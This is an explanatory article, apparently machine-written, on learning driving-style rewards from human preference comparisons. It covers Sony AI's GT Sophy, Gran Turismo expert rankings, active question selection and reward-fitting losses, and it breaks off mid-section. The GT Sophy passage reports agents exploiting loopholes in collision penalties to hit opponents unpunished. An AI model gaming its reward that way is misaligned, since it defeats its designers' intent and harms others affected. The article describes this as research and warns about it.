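# Learning reward functions for driving styles from preference data

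## Why driving style is learned from comparisons

Learning from preference data can train an automated driver to drive in a particular style, such as cautiously or aggressively, when nobody can write that style down as a formula. People watch pairs of recorded drives and mark which drive in each pair shows more of the desired style. A program fits a numerical reward to their answers, and a driving agent then learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as it can. The method is a form of preference-based reinforcement learning, which researchers have also used on simulated robots and video games. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Sony AI that used the method to learn separate rewards for fast, aggressive and timid driving in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7.

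Driving style here means how a driver does the task, such as how closely they follow the car ahead, how readily they pass, and whether they give way. It is separate from whether they complete the task. Two drivers can finish a race in the same place and the same time even if one of them forced three cars off the road.

### GT Sophy and the price of a collision

Sony AI ran into the problem some years earlier with GT Sophy, an agent it built to race the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, the previous game in the series. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that the agent could lap faster than 95% of the players in their reference data within a day or two of training. Good sportsmanship took longer to achieve. Peter Wurman, who led the project, says in Jalopnik's *Sony Trained An AI To Be So Good At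 Gran Turismo* that "we all underestimated how hard it would be" to get it right without making the agent too aggressive or too timid.

GT Sophy learned by reinforcement learning. It tried actions, received positive or negative numbers for the results, and shifted towards behaviour that scored higher. To teach it not to hit other cars, the team first tried the obvious method of giving it a negative number for every contact. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent then sometimes braked around opponents or gave way when they came near, partly because it received the same penalty for collisions that other drivers had caused. The team later trained an agent with very large collision penalties to show the effect more clearly. That agent pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and drove on alone.

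The designers next tried to penalize the agent only for collisions that were its fault, which required a rule for assigning blame. In racing, stewards review incidents and hand out penalties, but the game only flagged contact. The team considered training a classifier on collisions labeled with the car at fault, but had too few labeled collisions, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. Every version had loopholes, and the agents found ways to hit opponents without being penalized. Just over a week before the first match against top players in July 2021, Sony tested its agents against strong drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked those who tried to pass. The team heard that officials would throw such agents out of the real event.

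The main fix was to bring back the penalty for any contact, at a small size, and add more selective penalties. The penalty for rear-ending another car grew with the square of the speed difference. On the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, the agent also received an extra penalty for contact it had probably caused, such as sideswiping someone on a straight. GT Sophy lost the July match 86–70, receiving two collision infractions and a warning while the humans received one infraction. It won the October rematch 104–52.

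The penalty for any contact made the first agents timid but not the later ones. Sony AI attributes the difference to better driving around other cars and a better set of training opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while agents that trained against accident-prone opponents developed what the team calls "learned helplessness" and kept away from everyone. The same collision penalty can therefore produce different levels of aggression. This is an argument against tuning penalties by hand, since each change elsewhere in the training can undo the tuning. Learned rewards could have the same problem, since they are also numbers used in the same kind of training.

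People still decided much of the driving style by eye. Wurman and colleagues saved policies (the trained controllers that drive the car) throughout training, and a committee reviewed test scores, plots and videos to pick the most competitive and best behaved. Test drivers then raced against the finalists, and their subjective reports counted in the decision. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many variations of the reward until the test drivers accepted the result, then had the car switch to a slightly more competitive policy after 2,100 metres. Training a policy that could drive in traffic took 21 PlayStations between 7 and 12 days, and much of the human judgement came only after that training. Preference learning collects that judgement earlier and uses it to set the reward.

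### "Aggressive" has no agreed measure

Measuring aggression and putting the measurement straight into the reward would be simpler than learning it from comparisons. This more or less works for speed, because everyone accepts lap time as a measure. When Muslimani and colleagues compared drives for speed, they could use lap times instead of a human judge.

Aggression in driving is hard to measure directly. Racing tolerates a small amount of accidental contact, but the rules on other contact are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, including how the contact affects the cars immediately afterward. Suppose one car taps another from behind. If the car ahead braked a fraction of a second early going into a corner, the tap may have been unavoidable. On an open straight, it looks like bullying, and on a public road it is an accident in either case. The judgment depends on who is watching,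 which rules they have in mind and what else was happening, none of which a contact sensor records.

Even within Sony AI, "aggressive" has meant different things. In 2021, the complaint about aggressive agents was that they pushed and blocked. The 2026 study associates aggressive driving with more collisions, more trips off the track and possibly more frequent attempts to overtake, but does not include blocking as an indicator. It describes timid driving as a tendency to keep a distance. Both usages of "aggressive" are reasonable, but a formula that captured one would miss part of the other.

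### A small racing reward

Reinforcement learning breaks a drive into steps, ten per second in GT Sophy's case. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation (its speed and position, the road ahead, the cars nearby) and chooses an action, here a steering input and a throttle or brake setting. The policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in all or part of a drive.

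After every step the reward function gives the agent a number. The sum of those numbers over a trajectory is the return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. GT Sophy's was 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 35% of an immediate one. Training changes the policy to increase its expected return. If a drive that includes a shove has a higher return than one that doesn't, training makes the policy more likely to shove.

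Racing rewards are commonly weighted sums of measured quantities, called reward features, each multiplied by a number called its reward weight. Wurman and colleagues describe GT Sophy's reward as a "hand-tuned linear combination" of such features, and *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) still uses the same kind of sum. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) generated reward components automatically, and they fell into much the same categories as those in the hand-written reward: progress, collisions, leaving the track, and passing. This weakly suggests that people disagree less about which features belong in a racing reward than about how much each should count.

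Three features are enough to show how style gets into the numbers. Progress is the distance gained along the centre line of the track. Overtaking is the ground gained on nearby opponents, and it turns negative when they gain on the agent. Wurman and colleagues needed a feature of this sort because an agent with only a progress reward would settle in behind a fast opponent and collect its metres without risking a pass. Collision is the squared difference in velocity between the two cars at the moment of contact. With the default weights that Muslimani and colleagues list for racing in Gran Turismo 7, and leaving the other features aside, the reward at each step is

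$$r = 1.0 \times \text{progress} + 0.5 \times \text{overtaking} - 0.5 \times \text{collision}.$$

Now take two ways of spending three seconds behind another car. The distances and speeds are invented, and discounting is left out.

| | Stays behind | Forces its way past |
|---|---|---|
| Progress (m) | 150 | 160 |
| Ground gained on the other car (m) | 0 | 10 |
| Squared speed difference at contact (6 m/s) | 0 | 36 |
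| Return with the default weights | 150 | 147 |
| Return with the collision weight cut from 0.5 to 0.2 | 150 | 157.8 |

Under the default weights, patience scores three points higher than the shove. With the lower collision weight, the shove scores almost eight points higher. The two score equally at a collision weight of about 0.42, but that value would change for a different corner or a harder bump. Nobody can tell by intuition whether a firm but fair racer should have a weight of 0.40 or 0.45.

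A person who watches both clips can probably say at once which is the more aggressive. That answer is a preference label: a record that a judge placed one trajectory above another on a stated criterion. (The judge need not *like* the drive. "More aggressive" is a criterion, and so is "more timid".) Write $w_p$, $w_o$ and $w_c$ for the sizes of the three weights. A reward for aggressive driving should give the forced pass the higher return, which requires

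$$10\,w_p + 10\,w_o > 36\,w_c.$$

The judge's one answer rules out a whole region of weights, including the default ones, even though the judge knows nothing about weights. Answers about pairs that differ in other ways rule out other parts of the remaining region. Judges also make mistakes and contradict each other, so in practice researchers do not require every inequality implied by the answers to hold. They usually fit probabilities instead, most often with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two trajectories' returns into the probability that a judge prefers the first.

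### From recorded drives to a finished driver

The whole procedure runs in five steps:

1. Record drives that differ in style. If all the cars behave alike, there is nothing to judge.
2. Have a judge compare them, and store the answers as preference labels.
3. Fit a reward function whose returns put the drives in the order that the judge did.
4. Train a policy on the fitted reward.
5. Check whether the policy drives in the style that the designers meant.

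Training a policy on a reward that agrees with the labels can still go wrong, because the labels cover only recorded drives and the policy soon produces drives that no judge has seen. GT Sophy's agents found loopholes in carefully written penalties, and a fitted reward can have loopholes too. One safeguard is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains, so that judges see its new behavior. Muslimani and colleagues instead gathered their labels beforehand. Their aggressive agents still collided and left the track far more often than their timid ones, so labels from recorded drives can be enough to separate two styles.

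### Earlier work on comparisons

Two projects brought comparisons to driving in 2017. Sadigh and colleagues asked people to choose between short simulated drives and learned the weights of a driving reward from their answers. An algorithm chose each new pair based on how much the answer would reveal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) sought a method for any task where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify it. Judges watched two clips of one or two seconds each, then marked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model learned from these answers while the agent trained, and the team found that the steady supply of new comparisons kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

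In one demonstration, Christiano and colleagues taught an agent a driving style, though they did not call it that. The goal of Enduro, an Atari racing game, is to overtake as many cars as possible. The team used about 1,300 comparisons to teach the agent to keep level with the other cars instead. The game's own score cannot be used to train this behaviour because it rewards the opposite, and the team say it is unclear how anyone would write a suitable reward by hand. They report that novel behaviours like this one took about an hour of human effort. They had no true reward to score the agent against, so the evidence for success is qualitative. They stated the goal in words and showed videos.

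Christiano and colleagues use comparisons instead of demonstrations because some behaviour is too hard for humans to demonstrate, such as controlling robots with many joints and inhuman bodies. This reason applies less well to driving, since anyone with a licence can show what timid driving looks like. It applies somewhat better at GT Sophy's pace, which hardly any human can match. Comparisons also suit racing games because the person whose judgement counts may be a designer or a steward, who can tell good racing from bad without being able to produce it.

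In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) set out to help game designers. They argued that studios make little use of reinforcement learning partly because it lets studios specify what a character achieves but not how. In their proposal, an engineer first trains the character to do its task. A designer, who writes no code, then watches short clips and picks those that show more of the wanted style. Further training uses a "style-reward" based on these choices. Because the character can already do its task, trying another style should take much less training than starting from scratch.

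Aytemiz and colleagues also saw the main difficulty with adding style on top of a task. The character stops doing its job if the style reward weighs too much, nothing visibly changes if it weighs too little, and a designer can't interpret the ratio between the two. They addressed this with an automatic scheduler that makes the style as strong as possible while keeping task performance above a minimum set by the designer. They gave the example of a racing driver who should be as reckless as possible and still finish the level within 30 seconds, but the system they built ran on a simplified two-dimensional navigation task.

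## Producing the drives and collecting the labels

The recorded drives have to differ before a label on them can help to fit a reward. In a reward that is a weighted sum, the reason is easy to see. Write $\Phi(A)$ for the feature totals of drive A (its progress, its ground gained on opponents, its collisions) and $w$ for the weights. A reward agrees with a judge who places A above B if

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) > 0.$$

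When the totals are equal, the left side is zero for all weights, so a label on that pair gives no information about the weights.

The drives also have to differ in more than one way. If every driver who passes more also hits other cars proportionally more, a judge could easily rank the drives from timid to aggressive, but nobody could tell from the ranking whether the passing or the contact had mattered. So the collection needs some drivers who pass cleanly and some who hit things without gaining anything.

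Researchers get this variety in several ways. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on different reward functions for Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which an agent lands a small spacecraft, and recorded them all. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, created 19 plausible reward functions for road driving after discarding ones that encouraged crashing. They computed the best drive under each function in 40 simulated traffic situations, which gave them a pool of 7,000 pairs to ask people about.

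Training a separate agent for every style in Gran Turismo would take a lot of time and hardware, since one GT Sophy policy took a week or more to train on 21 consoles. For the aggressive and timid data, Muslimani and colleagues instead recorded a single style-conditioned policy, which takes a style setting as an extra input. But someone had to define those settings before any expert saw a race. If the agent never blocks, for example, rankings of its races provide no information about how to reward blocking.

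### 79 races and 118 pairs

All the races took place on the Circuit de la Sarthe, a 13.6 km track with long straights. The agent started last, behind 19 opponents, and raced them for three laps. It drove 19 of the game's 552 cars, which the team picked to cover the range from slow to fast. In some races the opponents were the game's built-in drivers, and in others they were copies of the agent.

The team first recorded 45 races in nine groups of five. Every race in a group had the same car and the same kind of opponent. They threw out two races that the agent failed to finish, which left two of the groups with four races each. They then recorded 36 more in twelve groups of three, all against built-in drivers. Experts watched the videos and ranked the races in each group from most aggressive to most timid.

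A ranking of $n$ races contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, since each race sits above or below every other one in its group. That gives the total:

| Races in the group | Groups | Races | Pairs per group | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 35 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 3 | 36 |
| Total | 21 | 79 | | 118 |

Grouping the races by car made them easier to rank and kept a car's power from being mistaken for its driver's style. A fast car that starts last will pass more opponents than a slow one, even if both drivers are polite. However, the labels cover few of the possible comparisons. The 79 races could form 3,081 pairs, and the experts ordered under 4% of them. None of the labels compares driving in different cars, such as a hatchback and a racing car.

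The 118 pairs also contain less information than 118 separate judgements would. If an expert ranks race A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows. An expert who judged the three pairs separately might have contradicted themselves, which would have suggested that the races were hard to tell apart, but a ranking can't record a contradiction. A single ranking mistake can also produce several wrong labels. Accidentally putting the most aggressive race of five at the bottom of its group reverses four.

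Ranking whole races takes time. Solo laps of Sarthe average about four and a half minutes across the game's cars, so the experts would have needed roughly 18 hours to watch all 79 three-lap races in full. Collecting ratings takes less work per pair. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Muslimani and colleagues used existing data in which people had scored each clip. One person's 159 ratings became 9,195 pairs after the team dropped the ties. But a rater has to apply the same scale from the first clip to the last, and in Gran Turismo would have to do so across 19 very different cars.

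Converting rankings to pairs can also lose information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, considers data that mixes several people's preferences, or one person's preferences in different moods. He cites a theoretical result which implies that pairwise comparisons cannot always separate such a mixture, so he uses rankings of more than two options. If two Gran Turismo experts had different ideas of aggression, the original rankings might have helped to distinguish them where the pairs alone might not.

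### The working definition of aggressive and timid

Muslimani and colleagues treat collisions, trips off the track and attempts to overtake as signs of aggression. They expect fewer of all three from a timid driver, who keeps a distance.

When they test their agents, they count these events by fixed rules. A collision counts if the car is moving towards the other car faster than a set threshold. The car counts as off the track as soon as any tyre leaves it. An overtaking "attempt" is a change from behind an opponent to ahead of it while the two cars are within 40 metres of each other, so pulling alongside and then dropping back does not count.

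The definition puts clumsiness and assertiveness on the same scale. A driver who keeps sliding off at corners without going near anyone would score high on one indicator of aggression and low on the other two. An expert watching the video would probably call that driver bad rather than aggressive.

So it matters whether the experts ranked by the indicators or by overall impression. Muslimani and colleagues write in the main text that they expressed preferences based on the indicators, but in the appendix they write that the experts had no metadata and judged from the videos alone. Both can be true if the experts watched the videos for contact and excursions.

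The difference affects how much the later results can prove. The team tests the finished agents by counting collisions, excursions and overtakes. If the experts were looking for those same events, a high count in the "aggressive" agent shows that the learning procedure carried the definition through from the labels to the driving. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the definition is a good one. If the experts went by overall impression, the same count would be evidence that the indicators match what people see as aggression. The published description doesn't settle which of these happened. It also doesn't give the number of experts or say how often they agreed. (In the Lunar Lander study, the one expert was an author of the paper.)

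### Labels from lap times

For the "fast" labels, the team recorded 56 solo drives by the built-in drivers in the same 19 cars. A program repeatedly drew five drives at random, ranked them by lap time, and kept each pair the first time it came up. This produced 1,429 of the $56 \times 55 / 2 = 1{,}540$ possible pairs, or 93%. Reaching that coverage takes about 400 random draws, far more than anyone would want to rank by eye.

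These labels contain no subjective judgement, and apart from timing errors they always identify the quicker lap correctly. They are less clear as evidence about driving, because the program drew pairs from the whole pool without separating the cars. If the 56 drives were spread evenly over the 19 cars, only about 55 of the 1,540 possible pairs would compare two drives in the same car. In nearly all the rest, one car is faster than the other, so a poor lap in a racing car beats an excellent lap in a family hatchback. The labels are therefore mostly evidence that covering the track quickly is good, and they provide little information about what a quick driver does differently from a slow one in the same car.

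### Choosing the next question

Automatic labels require no human effort, so the team could label almost every pair. When a person has to answer, a program can save effort by choosing the most informative pair. Sadigh and colleagues introduced a rule for this in their 2017 driving study, and Basu and colleagues give it in the following form.

The program keeps a belief, which is a probability for each candidate set of weights $w$. After the person gives answer $a$ to question $q$, it multiplies the probability of each candidate by $P(a \mid w, q)$, the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer, and rescales the results. Candidates that made the answer unlikely lose most of their share. The "volume" that an answer removes is the average loss before rescaling:

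$$V(q,a) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(a \mid w, q)\big].$$

Since the program doesn't know the answer in advance, it picks the question with the highest expected removal:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_w \sum_a P(a \mid w, q)\, V(q,a).$$

For a choice between two drives, let $p$ be the probability of the answer "A", averaged over the current belief. The expected removal is then $2p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = \tfrac12$, so the program selects the pair whose answer is hardest to predict.

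Unfortunately, it is also unable to predict the answer when the two drives look the same. A person comparing near-duplicates will guess, whatever their preferences are, so $p = \tfrac12$ and the pair gets the top score. Bıyık proposes choosing questions by the information that the answer is expected to bring. The standard measure of this, for two possible answers, is

$$I(q) = h(p) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[h(P(A \mid w, q))\big],$$

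where $h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the person's weights, because the person is partly guessing.

Here is how the two measures score three invented questions, when the program thinks it equally likely that a passenger wants speed or calm:

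| Question | Chance of choosing the first drive if they want speed | Same chance if they want calm | Expected volume removed | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical drives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A brisk pass or hanging back | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| A clean drive or a crash | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |

Both measures reject the third question, whose answer everyone knows. Only the information measure separates the first from the second.

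Muslimani and colleagues didn't choose questions this way for the racing data. They had little need to, with two reward weights to learn and groups of at most five races. The method is more useful when there are many weights, or when the judge is a car owner who will put up with at most 20 questions. But it depends on the program having the right features. If someone dislikes a drive for a reason that no feature measures, the program will keep choosing questions that are informative about the wrong things.

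### Asking for more than a choice

Another way to ask fewer questions is to get more information from each answer. Bıyık has people move a slider between the two drives to show how much they prefer one. A plain choice shows only which drive has the higher return, while a slider position short of the end also gives an estimate of the difference, which narrows the weights down much further. The program also has to learn how each person uses the slider, since the same difference may lead one person to push it to the end and another to barely move it. Bıyık proves that if people answered without error, the worst-case error with slider answers would be no larger than with plain choices on the same questions.

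Basu and colleagues ask people for a reason. After choosing a drive, the person answers a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? The program assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference between the two drives:

$$P(f \mid w, q) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_f\, w_f\, |\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta_f\, w_i\, |\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|\big)}.$$

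The constant $\beta_f$ sets how reliably people name the right feature. At zero their answers are random, and as $\beta_f$ grows the probability that they name the right feature approaches one.

In the invented three-second clips from the racing example, the forced pass gained 10 metres on the other car and had a squared speed difference of 36 at contact. For someone who prefers the forced pass, its gains outweigh the contact. If they add that the pass itself was the main reason, then most likely $10\,w_o > 36\,w_c$, so overtaking has more than 3.6 times the weight of collision. The choice alone couldn't establish that, because the gains also include extra progress, which might have been needed to outweigh the contact.

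In the main test, ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the extra feature question. Basu and colleagues fitted a reward to each set of answers and showed the students the drives each reward produced in ten new traffic situations. The students chose the drive from the reward learned with the extra feature question 74% of the time. The group was small, but the students compared the two methods' drives directly, so the result doesn't depend on a score computed by the researchers.

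The feature questions may also have made people's choices between drives more reliable. In a pilot with a few people, the team estimated a reliability constant of 1.6 for comparisons asked alone and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a feature question. If one drive is better by half a unit of reward, people would pick it 69% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. Part of the gap probably arose because the program chose pairs that differed in only a few features when it was going to ask for a reason, and such pairs are easier to judge.

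People don't always know their reasons, so Basu and colleagues also tried an "I don't know" option. In simulation, after 40 questions with this option, the program gave a probability of about 0.8 to weights close to the true ones, compared with 0.6 when people had to answer every time. The team then had the program predict when someone would skip and account for this when choosing questions. That probability fell to 0.23, although they had expected a further gain. They suspect that the volume rule works badly with this model of skipping. The figures come from a single set of true weights, so the size of the drop may differ for other weights.

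Feature questions would have suited the Gran Turismo experts well. "Was it the contact, the passing or the running wide?" is a question that any racing steward can answer, and 21 rankings with reasons attached would have shown whether the experts were going by the indicators. The weakness is that people can only name features on the list. (Basu and colleagues had seven, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.)

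### Asking during the drive

All these methods collect people's answers before or after a drive. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) collect them during the drive. They first train the car in simulation on a wide range of preferences about lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. On the road, the car then only has to identify which of these its passenger holds, by offering a choice between two actions it could take next.

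The program asks only when the answer could improve what the car does. Let $Q(s,a;\omega)$ be the return that the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the passenger has preferences $\omega$. Given a belief $b$ about those preferences, the best the car can do is

$$U(b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim b}\,Q(s,a;\omega).$$

The expected value of asking is the average of $U$ after each possible answer, minus $U$ now:

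$$\text{EVOI} = P(a_1)\,U(b_1) + P(a_2)\,U(b_2) - U(b).$$

Here $P(a_1)$ is the chance that the passenger picks action $a_1$, and $b_1$ is the belief after that answer. The car asks the question with the highest value, provided that it exceeds a threshold. (Myers and colleagues' printed equation has the maximum inside the average. Taken literally that makes the value of every question zero, so the version above follows their description in words.)

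Suppose the car comes up behind a slow vehicle and can either brake or move right and pass. Passing is worth 10 to an impatient passenger and 2 to a nervous one, while braking is worth 4 and 8. If the car assigns equal probability to both types, either action is worth 6 on average. If it first asked which action the passenger preferred and got a reliable answer, it would get 10 or 8, an average of 9, so the question is worth 3. If both types preferred braking, the question would be worth nothing, even if the car had no information about the passenger's type.

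Myers and colleagues tested this on 22 people who used a web page to answer questions about a simulated highway drive. They compared it with asking at random moments and with asking whenever the car was uncertain about the value of its best action.

| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
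| Gap between actual and preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question repeated at the next step | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The new method had the best average on every measure. Its advantages over random timing were statistically significant for all the ratings, but its only significant rating advantage over the uncertainty method was for asking at important points. As the last row shows, the car kept asking a question whose answer did not make it more certain, which may explain why uncertainty is a poor trigger.

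The simulation paused to give the people in this study time to think. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in city traffic. A racing car at Sarthe covers well over 50 metres in a second, so nobody could answer before it reached the corner. Questions about the next action also miss behaviour that takes longer to show. Tailgating another car for half a lap is aggressive because it lasts that long, and no single choice between "slower" and "faster" captures that.

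### Labels from a passenger's emotions

A car could avoid asking its passenger questions by watching how they react. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a sensor gives an emotion score at every moment. The drive with the higher average score in a pair counts as preferred, so the passenger doesn't have to remember or compare whole trips.

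The program uses these labels to adjust three weights, for speed, smooth acceleration and avoiding motion sickness. The weight for collision risk stays fixed, so that a passenger's labels can't make the car accept more risk. To decide which drives to compare, the program uses a rule that ranks pairs in the same order as volume removal. It skips any pair whose feature totals differ by less than $10^{-8}$, which excludes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates.

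There were no real passengers. Mo and colleagues invented three and computed their emotions from formulas. "Bob", for instance, has the score

$$e = v - 2|a_x| - 3|a_y| - 4M,$$

where $v$ is speed, $a_x$ and $a_y$ are acceleration along and across the road, and $M$ is motion sickness on a scale from 0 to 10. "Alice" cares only about speed. "Zoey" also likes speed, but her score drops to $-1000$ or below as soon as her sickness reaches 1. With three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness for each passenger, there were nine cases, and the average emotion score improved in seven of them.

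This tests whether the program can recover a preference when the emotion signal is accurate. The study has no evidence on whether a real passenger's face or pulse would provide such a signal. A phone call may upset a passenger, and the program would count that against the driving. Averaging is also a problem, because two seconds of fright make up only a thirtieth of the score for a 60-second drive, though they may be the only part the passenger remembers.

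Emotion labels are also unsuitable for some purposes. They can show which drive a passenger enjoyed, but a game designer who wants an aggressive opponent needs to know which drive was more aggressive, and that may not be the one the passenger enjoyed.

### Effort, noise and bias

| Source of labels | Effort for people | Noise | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rank videos | High: whole races to watch | Unknown for the racing data | The experts' own idea of the style |
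| Lap times | None | Almost none | Differences between cars swamp differences in driving |
| Program chooses each pair | Fewer questions | Higher if the chosen drives are hard to tell apart | Blind to anything outside the feature list |
| Feature questions | One more question per pair | Lower in a small pilot | People can name only the listed features |
| Questions during the drive | Interruptions, with little time to answer | Not measured under real time pressure | Favours style that shows in a single action |
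| Passenger's emotions | None, but the car needs a sensor | Unknown outside simulation | Moods with other causes, and enjoyment in place of style |

Researchers have also taken labels from a vision-language model and from drivers' reactions to an assistance system.

Expert rankings of video seem like the right choice for racing styles because the opinion that counts is a steward's or designer's, the style shows over whole laps, and nobody needs an answer in real time. The largest gap in the Gran Turismo data is the lack of an estimate of label noise. A second expert could provide one with little effort by ranking the same 21 groups without seeing the first expert's order. If the two agreed on 100 of the 118 pairs, a learned reward that matched the first expert on 100 would be doing about as well as another human. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the pairs a learned reward gets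 wrong are failures of the reward or races that the experts couldn't separate either.

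## Fitting a reward to the labels

A program can now search for reward weights that give a higher return to the drive the judge placed higher. Usually no weights fit every label, so the program needs a loss function, a number that measures how badly a given set of weights fits. It changes the weights in small steps to reduce that number. Loss functions differ greatly in how they treat a label that doesn't fit. The standard one is cross-entropy. Muslimani and colleagues found that setting weights by hand remained laborious even when people could see a score for how well each attempt matched the labels. They proposed another loss function, Soft-TAC, to let a program learn weights that maximise that score.

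### From returns to probabilities

When the reward is a weighted sum, the return of drive A is $G_w(A) = w \cdot \Phi(A)$, the weights times the feature totals, with later steps possibly discounted. The program adds up each drive's features once and can then compute its return under any weights. For a labelled pair it needs only the difference. Let the margin $m$ be the return of the drive that the judge placed higher, minus the return of the other:

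$$m = w \cdot \Delta\Phi, \qquad \Delta\Phi = \Phi(\text{higher}) - \Phi(\text{lower}).$$

A positive margin means that the weights agree with the label.

With GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896, the first 50 seconds of a race would carry over 99% of the weight, even though the expert ranked whole races. Muslimani and colleagues give a fitting formula that sums rewards without a discount. But such a sum can't rank laps by speed, because everyone who completes a lap has made the same total progress. Ranking laps by speed requires either a discount or clips of equal duration.

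Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that the judge places A above B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}.$$

When two trajectories have equal returns, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance that a person prefers the one with the higher return is 73% when the returns differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. The model therefore assumes that people make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones. It also assumes that people compare trajectories by their returns, which is debatable.

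### Cross-entropy on one pair of races

The cross-entropy loss for a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's answer. Written with the margin, it is

$$\ell_{CE}(m) = -\log P = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big).$$

The program averages this over all labels. (It treats a tie as half a label in each direction.) Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{CE}}{\partial w} = -(1 - P)\,\Delta\Phi,$$

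so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\lambda$ adds $\lambda(1-P)\,\Delta\Phi$ to the weights. The weights move towards the features of the drive that the judge placed higher. They move furthest when the model gave the judge's answer a low probability.

Take two races that differ only in the three seconds of the earlier example, where one driver waits and the other forces a way past. The forced pass adds 10 metres of progress, 10 metres gained on the other car and a squared speed difference of 36 at contact. The judge marks that race as more aggressive. Hold the progress weight at 1.0 and start the other two at their default size of 0.5. The margin is

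$$m = 10 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 36 = -3,$$

so the model gives the judge's answer a probability of 4.7%, and the loss is 3.05. With a learning rate of 0.001, three steps are enough to reverse the order:

| | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Margin | Probability of the judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | −3.00 | 5% |
| After step 1 | 0.510 | 0.466 | −1.67 | 16% |
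| After step 2 | 0.518 | 0.435 | −0.50 | 38% |
| After step 3 | 0.524 | 0.413 | 0.37 | 59% |

The collision weight moves 3.6 times as far as the overtaking weight because the races differ by 36 on the collision feature and by 10 on the overtaking feature. This gap is partly due to the arbitrary choice of units. Muslimani and colleagues removed much of this effect by using Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

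### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A simpler measure of fit is to count how many pairs the reward puts in the judge's order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this count into the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), as a score for people choosing between finished reward functions. It is a version of Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

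$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ no longer denotes a probability. It is the number of pairs that the reward and the judge put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only according to the judge. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

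In their example, a car can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is to drive safely 90% of the time and crash 10% of the time, for an average return of 4. This reward ranks the fourth option above staying parked, while a sensible person would do the reverse. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so TAC is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

Suppose the crash penalty is 90 instead of 50. The risky driver's average is then 0, the same as the parked car's, and TAC rises to $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.91$. With a penalty of 100, the reward ranks every pair as the labels do, and TAC is 1.

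When there are no ties, TAC is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one. A score of 0.6 means 80% of the pairs are in the right order.

Gradient descent can't use TAC directly because the score has no slope to follow. A small change in the weights usually leaves every pair of drives in the same order, so the score stays the same until two drives swap places, and then it jumps.

### Soft-TAC

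Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve. Let $y$ be 1 if the judge placed the first drive of a pair higher, −1 if the second, and 0 for a tie. Soft-TAC is the average over all pairs of

$$y \cdot \tanh(\alpha\, \Delta G),$$

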